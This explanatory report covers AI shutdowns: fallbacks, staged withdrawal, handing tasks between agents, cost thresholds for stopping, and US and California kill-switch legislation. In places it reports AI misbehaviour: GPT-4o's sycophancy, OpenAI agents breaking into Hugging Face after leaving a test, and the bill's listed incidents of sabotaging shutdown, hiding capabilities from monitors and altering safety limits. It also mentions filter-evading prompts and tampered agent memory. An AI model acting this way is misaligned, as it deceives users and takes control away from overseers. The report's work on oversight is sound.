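OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests on both the old and new models before they switch, and to compare the answers, speed and cost. A customer can also send perhaps 5% of its live traffic to a second provider continuously, which keeps the prompts up to date and the account active. Large customers may be able to pay for reserved capacity. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says that big companies can afford a range of models, while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same few, so they face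 more disruption.

### Falling back to simpler software or people

Rule-based software follows instructions written in advance. A menu of fixed answers can replace a chatbot, and a rule that holds any payment over $1,000 to a new recipient can replace a fraud detection model. Such software is cheap and predictable, but it can't handle cases its author did not foresee.

A rule-based fallback also goes out of date if nobody uses it, as Knight Capital's Power Peg did. Its owner should therefore periodically run last month's real requests through it and measure how many it handles correctly. Requests it can't handle correctly should go to a person.

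People are the most flexible fallback, but there may be too few of them. Suppose a company receives 1,000 enquiries a day. The menu handles 600, and the five remaining staff can answer 50 each. That leaves 150 unanswered every day, and the backlog will last well beyond the shutdown unless the company adds more staff.

The remaining staff may also be out of practice, as the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have been. Aviation has had a similar problem for longer. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems can weaken their manual skills.

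The best test is to run a whole shift without the AI system, staffed by the people who would be on duty in an emergency. They may find that their logins have expired or that nobody remembers how to assign the work. Managers should measure errors as well as speed, because tired staff can keep up for a day by checking their work less.

### The steps of an orderly transition

An orderly transition uses the same fallbacks but moves work to them while the old system is still running. The steps usually overlap.

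1. **Stop accepting new work.** The operator turns away new customers and tasks but continues to serve existing ones. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further, in this way. Organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and inactive ones on 2 July. The rest can start no new training after 6 January 2027.
2. **Finish or safely abandon tasks in progress.** Short tasks run to the end. Longer ones stop where nothing is half done, such as between two payments, and the operator reverses any temporary changes, such as a silenced alarm.
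3. **Save state.** The operator copies conversations, queues, settings and a record of completed actions to somewhere the replacement can read them. It then loads the copy to check that it works.
4. **Move critical users first.** They get the first share of the replacement's capacity and of the staff's help. They should keep the old system until the new one has worked for a few days, so they are often the last to lose it.
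5. **Narrow the remaining functions.** The operator turns off risky or little-used features and makes records read-only. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives such a schedule for a tool that developers used to test models: existing tests became read-only on 31 October 2026, a month before the tool was due to shut down.
6. **Close.** The operator ends access and revokes credentials. Some operators first switch the old service off for an hour or two, so that forgotten dependencies come to light while they can still turn it back on.

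OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a popular older model, from ChatGPT on different dates for different customer groups. Most users lost it on 13 February 2026, but business and education customers could use it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, their own tailored versions of the chatbot, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had withdrawn the model once before and brought it back because some paying users said they needed more time to move and preferred the old model.

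### Why agents are harder to move

If a chatbot is shut down, a user can continue the conversation in another company's chatbot by pasting in the last few messages. An agent that is shut down while arranging a business trip may have already paid for the flight, put a hotel room on hold until 6 p.m. and asked a manager to approve the car. Its replacement needs all of this information and permission to act on it.

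Credentials are the first obstacle. If the old agent keeps its credentials until the new one is working, both can act and may book the same room. If staff revoke the old credentials first, nobody can confirm the hotel before 6 p.m. Staff can avoid both problems by giving the new agent read-only access at first and having it propose actions without carrying them out. Once its proposals look right, staff transfer the power to act from the old agent to the new one in a single step.

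An agent's memory is harder to transfer than a chat history. Its notes may suit only the old model, or may leave out something that the old software supplied automatically. An attacker may also have tampered with the notes, so someone should check them before the transfer, at least for instructions that the agent's owner did not write.

Half-finished actions need the most care, because a replacement that restarts the task may repeat them. Giving every action a unique number can prevent this, since a bank or hotel can then reject a second request with the same number. A good handover record lists the goal, the finished actions with their confirmation numbers, anything still waiting for a reply, and the deadlines.

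### Keeping access for critical customers

A developer can let some customers keep using the model while it restricts everyone else, so that those customers don't have to switch to another system. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, people use a company's agents to destabilise a small country's government and steal secrets about computer chips. The company limits the number of prompts it accepts per hour, but exempts safety-critical customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies that use the model for narrow purposes. The limit lasts several months while the company identifies the attackers and adds further controls.

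The exemption works in this case because the danger comes from other users. If the model itself is faulty, exempt customers keep receiving bad answers, as happened in the hijacking scenario.

Attackers may also break into an exempt customer's account, which is why the company in the leaked-model scenario withdraws access for everyone. The risk grows quickly with the length of the list. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance that an attacker controls one of its accounts, and that these chances are independent:

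- 20 customers: 1 − 0.99²⁰ = about an 18% chance of at least one compromised account
- 200 customers: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = about 87%

A developer should therefore keep the list short and review it before an emergency, when there is time to refuse customers who find the model convenient but don't need it. It can also accept requests only from the customer's known network addresses, limit the number of requests, and block any use outside the approved purpose, such as writing code when a hospital uses the model to summarise scans.

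Customers who lose access to the system will still need help, and several hospitals may compete for the same replacement. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, could coordinate fallbacks for critical infrastructure.

### What financial firms have to plan

Financial firms in the EU already have to plan for losing a technology supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022). It requires an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy has to allow for the supplier's failure, according to Unified Compliance's *Establish, implement, and maintain an exit plan*. A bank that uses an AI model to screen payments for fraud would probably have to comply.

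The Act (reproduced by Springlex, 2022) requires firms to be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business, limiting their compliance with regulations or harming service to their clients. They must identify alternatives, write an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. A more detailed standard, in Springlex's *Article 10 Exit from and termination of the contractual arrangements*, requires the plan to take account of persistent interruptions and the unexpected end of a contract. A bank whose plan assumes two months' notice would therefore probably not meet this standard.

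The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks and insurers to prepare for both a planned exit from a supplier and a "stressed" one, such as after the supplier collapses. An AI company's emergency shutdown is much closer to a stressed exit.

According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, the EU's Data Act requires a provider of data processing services to help a departing customer and take care to keep the service going during the switch. It is uncertain whether these duties cover access to AI models. Even if they do, the provider can hardly keep a model running after a government has ordered it shut down.

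### Notice periods

AI companies publish how much warning they give before retiring a model.

| Provider and type of model | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | At least 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI, preview models | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | At least 60 days |

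OpenAI doesn't always appear to follow its own minimum notice period. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave its API three months later, on 14 January 2027, and did not explain the shorter notice. ChatGPT users had only 15 days' notice before they lost GPT-4o in February. Anthropic gave 60 to 62 days' notice for each of the five models whose retirement dates it announced in 2026, though it had given about six months for Opus 3 in 2025.

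The US Department of War's slow switch away from Anthropic suggests that sixty days may be short even for a planned move. Customers who reach a model through an intermediary also have to wait for its instructions and follow them. Before Anthropic retired two models in June 2026, Make warned users of its automation service in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using those models would fail. Users had to find the affected steps and choose a new model for each.

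None of these notice periods protects customers in an emergency. OpenAI's minimums do not apply when safety or compliance requires a faster withdrawal. In the summer of 2026 its policy promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but OpenAI had removed that sentence by November. Anthropic's notice period is 60 days, but customers who read its announcement about Fable 5 in June had roughly an hour. A business that needs a month to change models should therefore keep a fallback that it can start within minutes, even if it works less well.

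### Example: a hospital's discharge summaries

A discharge summary tells a patient's family doctor what the hospital found, which medicines the patient now takes and what should happen next. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a hospital discharges 80 patients a day and an AI tool drafts every summary. A doctor needs 10 minutes to check a draft, or 25 minutes to write a summary from scratch.

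At 10 a.m. on a Tuesday, the tool's supplier phones the hospital to say that it is shutting down the model because the model sometimes leaves medicines out of summaries. The hospital is on the supplier's list of critical customers, but keeping access would only produce more faulty summaries.

In the first hour, the IT duty manager turns the tool off on every ward, which also prevents the supplier's software from switching to a model the hospital has never tested. Doctors set aside the unsigned drafts and use a form that copies medicines and test results directly from the patient's record. They start with patients who are about to leave on new blood thinners or insulin, for whom a missing medicine could be most dangerous. Patients don't have to stay in hospital just to wait for the full summary. A pharmacist checks the medicine list, the patient takes a copy home, and the summary follows later.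 Another pharmacist begins checking summaries that doctors signed after the fault appeared.

**The first day.** Writing every summary from scratch would take 20 extra hours of doctors' time:

80 × (25 − 10) = 1,200 minutes

The form reduces this. It cuts the time for the 50 simplest cases to 15 minutes each, so the extra work falls to about 12 hours:

50 × (15 − 10) + 30 × (25 − 10) = 700 minutes

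The hospital finds 8 extra hours by cancelling meetings and calling in two doctors for half a shift each. It is still 220 minutes short, so about nine of the longer summaries will be late. A senior doctor chooses which patients can safely wait, and the ward phones those patients' family doctors with anything urgent.

**The first week.** At nine late summaries a day, the backlog would pass 60 by the following Tuesday, so the hospital hires a temporary doctor for four hours a day from Wednesday. It also tests another company's model on 200 past cases, while two doctors check the drafts against the patients' records and count the missing medicines. The hospital needs an agreement letting the new company handle patient data, and getting it takes until Friday. One ward then tries the new model, with doctors checking every medicine against the record, while the other wards keep using the form.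 If the hospital had signed the agreement and run the test before the emergency, the ward's trial could have begun on Wednesday.

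## Stop at once, or withdraw in stages?

The hospital's supplier shut its model down the same morning, although a week's notice would have been much easier for the hospital. Whether a supplier should shut a model down immediately depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm it would do while customers move, and how much disruption a gradual move would avoid.

### A simple model

Five quantities are enough for a rough comparison:

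- p is the probability that the danger is real
- h is the harm per hour if it is real
- T is the number of hours an orderly transition takes
- S is the cost of the disruption from a sudden stop
- O is the cost of the disruption from an orderly transition

A sudden stop costs S. An orderly transition costs O plus the harm the system may do before it is off, which averages p × h × T. A sudden stop is therefore cheaper when:

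p × h × T > S − O

Suppose a fault would do $5 million of harm an hour and a transition takes 48 hours. A sudden stop would cost $12 million and a transition $2 million. If the danger is real, the transition allows $240 million of harm. The sudden stop costs an extra $10 million either way:

$10 million ÷ $240 million = about 4%

In this example, the operator should stop at once if it thinks the chance of real danger is above 4%. Waiting for better evidence, as many people would want to do before shutting down a working service, would be worse than stopping.

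Preparation changes the threshold a great deal:

| Situation | Harm during the transition, if the danger is real | Extra cost of a sudden stop | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $240 million | $10 million | About 4% |
| A tested fallback cuts S to $4 million | $240 million | $2 million | About 0.8% |
| An interim restriction removes 90% of the harm | $24 million | $10 million | About 42% |
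| Both | $24 million | $2 million | About 8% |

Stopping at once is easier to justify when customers have a fallback, because the shutdown disrupts them less. If an interim restriction, such as blocking the feature that seems to be at fault, would leave little harm while customers move, there is a stronger case for withdrawing in stages.

Restrictions usually cost something too. If this one cost $1 million, the operator should withdraw the system in stages without the restriction when p is below about 0.5%. When p is between about 0.5% and 38%, it should apply the restriction and then withdraw the system in stages. Above about 38%, it should stop the system at once.

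In the model, a stop ends the harm, which would otherwise continue at the same rate until the transition is over. In practice, harm often falls as customers leave. If they leave at a steady pace, the total harm is half as large, so the original threshold doubles to about 8%. A stop may also end only part of the harm, for example if a thief already has a copy of the weights.

The model also leaves out the option of keeping the system on while staff check whether the danger is real. Suppose p is 10% and a one-hour check would settle the question. The operator would pay for an hour of harm and a sudden stop only if the danger were real:

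10% × ($5 million + $12 million) = $1.7 million

That is much less than the $12 million cost of stopping at once, because the check will probably show that the system can stay on. But a 24-hour check would cost $13.2 million on average, so the check needs a deadline. If p were 80%, even the one-hour check would cost $13.6 million, so the operator should stop the system first and investigate afterwards.

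### Where the model fails

Some harm is immediate and irreversible. O'Brien and colleagues give the theft of a model's weights as an example. In such cases, the operator can replace h × T with the total loss. If that loss were $100 billion, a sudden stop would be worth an extra $10 million once the probability of the loss reached 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

Weighing probability against loss stops making sense for the worst outcomes. If the operator treats human extinction as an infinite loss, any probability above zero justifies a stop, and no advanced AI system could ever run. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate recoverable disasters, however severe, from extinction, irreversible collapse and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They give no probability for any of these outcomes. They also argue that evidence for one step towards such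 an outcome does not establish the rest. An agent's escape from its sandbox shows that the sandbox is weak, but not that the agent could spread worldwide or that every attempt to stop it would fail.

For catastrophic harm, a better rule is probably to stop a system before it can take an irreversible step, such as copying itself to outside servers. Staff can recognise such a step without estimating the chance of extinction.

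Even for ordinary harm, the operator may not know p. It should work out the threshold first, because it often won't need a precise estimate of p. If the threshold is 4% and the staff's estimates range from 10% to 50%, they should stop the system at once. If the estimates range from 1% to 10%, they can restrict the system while they find out more. Records of past alerts help staff estimate p for familiar faults but may mislead them about a new model. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors its models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate them and make them safe.

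Sometimes people may die whichever choice the operator makes. It can then count deaths instead of dollars. Suppose software that reads brain scans may have a fault that would cause 0.1 deaths an hour. Shutting it down suddenly would cause an average of 2 deaths through delayed treatment, and a 48-hour transition would cause 0.2:

(2 − 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 48) = about 38%

Comparing death tolls treats all deaths alike, but the fault and the shutdown may put different people at risk. Staff may also feel more responsible for deaths caused by ordering a shutdown than for deaths caused by waiting. Hospitals and their suppliers should discuss these issues before an emergency, since nobody will have time to settle them during one.

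### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fed people's anger and doubts and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a test in which ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone posing as a person with an eating disorder.

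Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it.

Those users' approval was poor evidence, because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks may have contributed to the problem. Delaying the release would have done very little harm, since nobody yet depended on the new version. At that point S − O was close to zero, so even weak doubts were a good reason to wait.

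| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | All users have it |
| Sunday 27 April | The problem is clear to OpenAI; late that night, staff change the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Staff begin a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. A change to it takes effect quickly because it requires no retraining, but the model keeps the tendencies it learned in training. OpenAI says the change reduced much of the harm, though it has published no measurement.

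The company says the rollback took a day because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Staff presumably moved traffic to the older version gradually and watched for errors. Moving everyone at once could have caused an outage. The service had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

By Sunday night p was practically 100%, so the choice depended on how much harm would continue during the rollback. Turning ChatGPT off for that day would have cut off at least 71 million people, even if each weekly user opened it only once a week:

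500 million ÷ 7 = about 71 million

A staged withdrawal was probably the right choice, because OpenAI had already changed the prompt and had a trusted older version available. The delay over the weekend is harder to defend. Changing a prompt is quick and easy to reverse, so OpenAI could have done it on weaker evidence than it needed for a full rollback.

### Why the company in Case 2 makes no exceptions

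O'Brien and colleagues' leaked-model scenario (Case 2) requires a much faster response. Company C has offered a very capable model for six months, and prompts written with a rival's leaked model are now getting past Company C's filters. The dangerous answers that get through include a process for developing airborne rabies.

Software automatically removes users it catches attacking the model. The security team then calls an emergency meeting, and the company withdraws the model immediately. It makes no exception for approved customers or red-teamers, the outside experts who look for the model's weaknesses, because the leaked model is good enough at hacking to help attackers take over those users' accounts.

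An allowlist usually works as an interim restriction, but it reduces the number of dangerous answers much more than it reduces the danger. Suppose attackers would get 100 dangerous answers during an orderly transition, and an allowlist would prevent 99. Under the model's formula, this is a 99% reduction in harm. But the remaining answer could contain a complete recipe, which the attackers could copy and share.

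The company's decision depends on how easily attackers could take over the approved accounts. A hospital with tightly restricted access would be a much harder target than a red-teamer with broad access. With a few days to prepare, the company might have been able to keep serving the hospital safely. In the scenario it has no time to check, so it moves safety-critical customers to simpler systems or human staff first. It restores the model only after it has used a copy of the leaked one to improve its detection software and tested the result.

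### How much evidence should a stop require?

The best argument for acting on weak evidence is that an operator can reverse a shutdown but often can't undo the harm a system does. The operator may also underestimate that harm because it sees only part of it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about eight days before OpenAI's own alert, so for more than a week the company could see none of the harm.

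Medical researchers already pause trials on uncertain evidence. O'Brien and colleagues note that AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson paused Covid-19 vaccine trials after participants fell ill, before anyone knew whether the vaccine was responsible. Independent advisers investigate and recommend whether to resume, and regulators review their advice. The process can be slow, and AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial. O'Brien and colleagues imagine that pausing an AI model could sometimes cost far less than pausing a trial and prevent more harm. But a vaccine trial is easier to pause than an AI service, because nobody yet relies on an unapproved vaccine.

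Those who favour restraint can point out that if an operator stops whenever p reaches 4%, up to 24 of every 25 stops will be false alarms. In the model, S is the same each time, but customers who have lost a service several times may leave for a less careful supplier, or for an open model that nobody can shut down. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if someone triggered it "too aggressively or without clear standards".

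Many customers are also poorly prepared to stop a system in an orderly way. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, which sells security software, 79% said they had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks benefits from alarming figures, but even half that share would be a serious problem.

A shutdown is also more disruptive if nobody knows how it will end. In June 2026, the US government said Fable 5 could return once Anthropic blocked the method of getting around its safeguards. In *AI #173*, thezvi called this impossible, because a model that is good at writing secure code will also be good at finding flaws. A week into the shutdown, he put the chance of it ending by 1 July at slightly under 50%. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, but until then customers had to plan without knowing whether they would lose the model for weeks or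 for good.

Each argument is right about a different kind of measure. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutting a model down. The first example supports this, because the $1 million restriction was worthwhile above about 0.5%, while a sudden stop was worthwhile only above 38%. The need for restraint is therefore a good reason to try a restriction first when one would work, but it is not a good reason to leave a suspect system unrestricted.

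### Commercial pressure

A company may calculate the threshold using only its own losses. Suppose the provider in the original example would pay for a tenth of the harm but for all of the disruption:

$10 million ÷ (10% × $240 million) = about 42%

This threshold is the same as with the interim restriction, but here nobody is safer. The provider would keep running a system with a 40% chance of causing $240 million of harm, mostly to people other than the provider.

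Debts and long-term contracts add to the pressure. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that slower growth could leave the company short of cash and more likely to default on its financing. A long shutdown would cut its income much more abruptly than slow growth.

But companies do sometimes accept costly delays. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. It also postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. thezvi had concluded from the company's prospectus a month earlier that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

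Customers did not yet have any of the models that Anthropic delayed. The same was true in August, when OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI told newsletter readers that some research and all customer products were unaffected. Delaying a future model costs a company money but doesn't break anything customers use, so it is weak evidence that the company would quickly withdraw a popular product.

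### Rivals who keep running

A company that stops may lose customers to one that doesn't. O'Brien and colleagues worry that less careful companies will profit at the expense of careful ones, at least until a serious incident. Open models may also catch up with the withdrawn one, so keeping it offline would prevent less harm over time.

Rivals can affect the safety benefit as well. Suppose 60% of the harmful use would move to a competitor's model with the same weakness. The stop would then prevent only 40% of the harm:

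$10 million ÷ (40% × $240 million) = about 10%

If the competitor stopped too, the threshold would fall back to about 4%. But any company under pressure can claim that its rivals would do the same harm, so it should have to show that their models have the same fault. Trying the same prompts on those models is often an easy way to test this.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about AI development as a whole. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as calling a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He supports slowing down, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

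AI companies share some interest in stopping dangerous systems. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring public anger and strict regulation on the whole industry. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours on a Saturday in September. Endorsing slower development is easier than agreeing that one lab should withdraw a profitable model while the others keep theirs.

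O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could share the cost of withdrawing a model. Shipowners already pool large losses through mutual insurance clubs, and AI developers could do the same. The club would need rules against free riders, such as members that release models carelessly because they expect the others to pay. It would also have to decide quickly whether a stop qualified for payment, or members would still hesitate to stop.

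### Reluctance after false alarms

People who have ordered several needless stops may wait longer before ordering another. O'Brien and colleagues call this alert fatigue, and note that the volume of security data also contributes to burnout and high turnover among security staff. New staff may then have to make these decisions with less experience recognizing real incidents.

A run of false alarms is weaker evidence than it feels. If 4% of alerts are real and they are independent of one another, 24 false alarms in a row are quite likely:

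0.96²⁴ = about 38%

The next alert still has a 4% chance of being real, but staff may treat it as if the chance were zero. Managers can make this worse by asking only whether a stop turned out to be necessary. A stop at p = 10% is the right decision in the original example, even though it will prove needless nine times out of ten. Reviewers should therefore judge staff on what they knew when they ordered the stop. Staff should still use each false alarm to improve the monitoring, because better alerts reduce needless stops without slowing the response to a real danger.

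### Do commitments made in advance help?

A company can set its thresholds before an emergency, when it is under less commercial pressure. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block its release, even if the evidence comes from testers' impressions and tests with users look good. This addresses the company's mistake in April 2025.

In September 2026, OpenAI halted the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. This is consistent with the promise, but OpenAI might have done so anyway. The company's 30-minute rule is less encouraging, because it did not prevent the long delay in stopping the September training run.

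Specific commitments are easier to enforce. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using newly trained AI in research on future models, and an auditor could check this from the company's records. It also says it will extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The second commitment leaves the company to judge its own progress while the delay costs it money.

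O'Brien and colleagues suggest building some commitments into software and backing others with penalties. Amodei has concluded that voluntary measures are not enough and wants the US government to make safety rules law. A law would also reduce companies' fear of losing customers to less careful rivals, at least those in the same country.

Any threshold set in advance may be wrong for an emergency that nobody foresaw. The commitment should therefore limit only how long staff may keep a system running. Staff should always be free to stop it on weaker evidence than the plan requires, but should have to record a reason for continuing once the evidence passes the threshold.

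## Who can order a shutdown?

A law on AI shutdowns can require a company to be able to stop its system while leaving the decision to the company. It can also let the state order a stop, but that power works badly without the requirement. The June 2026 order cut off all of Fable 5's users because Anthropic had no way to carry out a narrower stop.

By early December 2026, neither Congress nor California had passed a law written for this purpose.

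| Law or proposal | Must the company be able to stop? | Can the state order a stop? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Yes | Yes, after certain incidents | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | Yes | No | Failed to get fast-track passage in the Senate |
| California's recommendations | Yes, with independent tests | Yes, if a catastrophe is imminent | Needs legislation |
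| US export controls | No | Indirectly, by requiring a licence | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Company duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Not explicitly | Yes | Commission powers in force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | Yes | Yes | In force since January 2018 |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated 13 July, covers AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A system is covered only if the company also offers it to others and earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents'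 part in the Hugging Face break-in.

The revenue test may exempt new models. If it applies to each model separately, a new model is exempt until the January after it has earned $500 million, so the bill would not have covered Fable 5 in June. If it applies to all of a company's large models together, Anthropic would almost certainly have met the test. The draft lets Homeland Security update the definitions every year, so officials could settle which reading applies.

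Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", which means that the system has done one of the following:

- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- acted in a way its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
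- concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

Only the second requires damage, so officials could act early against a model that had begun to hide things. But an incident must already have occurred, so a credible warning that thieves were about to copy a model's weights would not be enough. The fear behind the June order, that foreign military intelligence might use Anthropic's models, would not be enough either.

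The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began during a test with a model OpenAI had not released. Government lawyers could argue that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", and a court might side with the company. Congress could fix this by excluding only incidents whose effects stay inside the test.

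The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must then preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials must verify the company's compliance themselves and report to Congress.

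A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that petitions at the last moment could therefore be shut down for a week before it gets a refusal. It also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The draft sets no expiry date for orders and no test for lifting them.

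Penalties reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. At Anthropic's estimated third-quarter revenue of $7.6 million an hour, the higher fine would be a small part of a day's sales:

$20 million ÷ ($7.6 million × 24) = about 11%

A company with one very popular model might therefore prefer to pay the fine. The company also gets notice and the chance of a hearing before it is fined. The stronger threat is probably the power to refer the case to the attorney general, who can sue the company in federal court.

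The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to introduce it again. He joins the leadership of the new Democratic House that month, so a second attempt would probably get a hearing.

### The AI Emergency Button Act

A bill proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require developers selling an advanced model in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let the developers, not the government, decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block.

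Senator Rand Paul blocked the AI "kill switch" bill, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

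Paul's example is a fair objection to a duty that covers every advanced model. It is a weaker objection to the House bill, because few makers of prescription software earn $500 million a year from it. The Senate can still take up Kennedy's bill in the ordinary way, but wider negotiations have not gone well either. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election.

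### California's second attempt

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to promptly carry out a full shutdown. OpenAI, Meta and Google had opposed the bill, and *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) quotes the industry's complaint of "technically infeasible requirements". OpenAI's Control Room has since made that complaint less convincing, at least for jobs on a developer's own servers.

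Newsom returned to the idea in an executive order on 18 September 2026. The order imposed no duty on AI companies, but it gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that one proposal before them was a shutdown switch that an independent organisation would test continually. Such testing would be a useful addition to the shutdown duty, since a switch that worked when installed can fail after the software around it changes.

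The resulting report goes further and recommends that the state be able to order a shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes this as a power for cases where a company refuses to contain its system. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control. The order would take effect at once, though the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order when the danger has passed.

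California's trigger therefore allows a stop before the first incident, but the federal draft's does not. California's also depends much more on judgement. A court can establish whether a model sabotaged a shutdown command, but calling something "imminent" is a prediction, and the officials making it may have only hours of evidence.

Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* says companies would have to prepare their containment plans with their cloud hosts, covering training and agents as well as public access. It adds that the report acknowledges the difficulty of disabling a model already running on independent outside servers. The federal bill has a similar limit. Rep. Ted Lieu says in an article posted by his office that the bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models.

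California has none of these powers yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January. Congress could overrule the state. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill on AI oversight, would bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors now wants to keep more protective state rules.

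Legal writers disagree about which government should act. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argue for Congress, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress does so. The argument for Congress seems stronger for emergency shutdowns, because an order from California could switch off a model that federal agencies and hospitals in other states use, and those states would have no say. This is a reason for Congress to pass a law, but it does little to justify California waiting indefinitely for one.

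### Export controls as a shutdown power

The June order used an existing power. US export rules let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. They can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which is why an export order could apply to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff.

Export controls are quick and carry both fines and criminal penalties, but they are poorly suited to a dangerous AI system. They restrict who may receive a technology, so they can't stop an American company from running a faulty model for American customers. A company with better identity checks could have obeyed the June order and kept most of its US service running.

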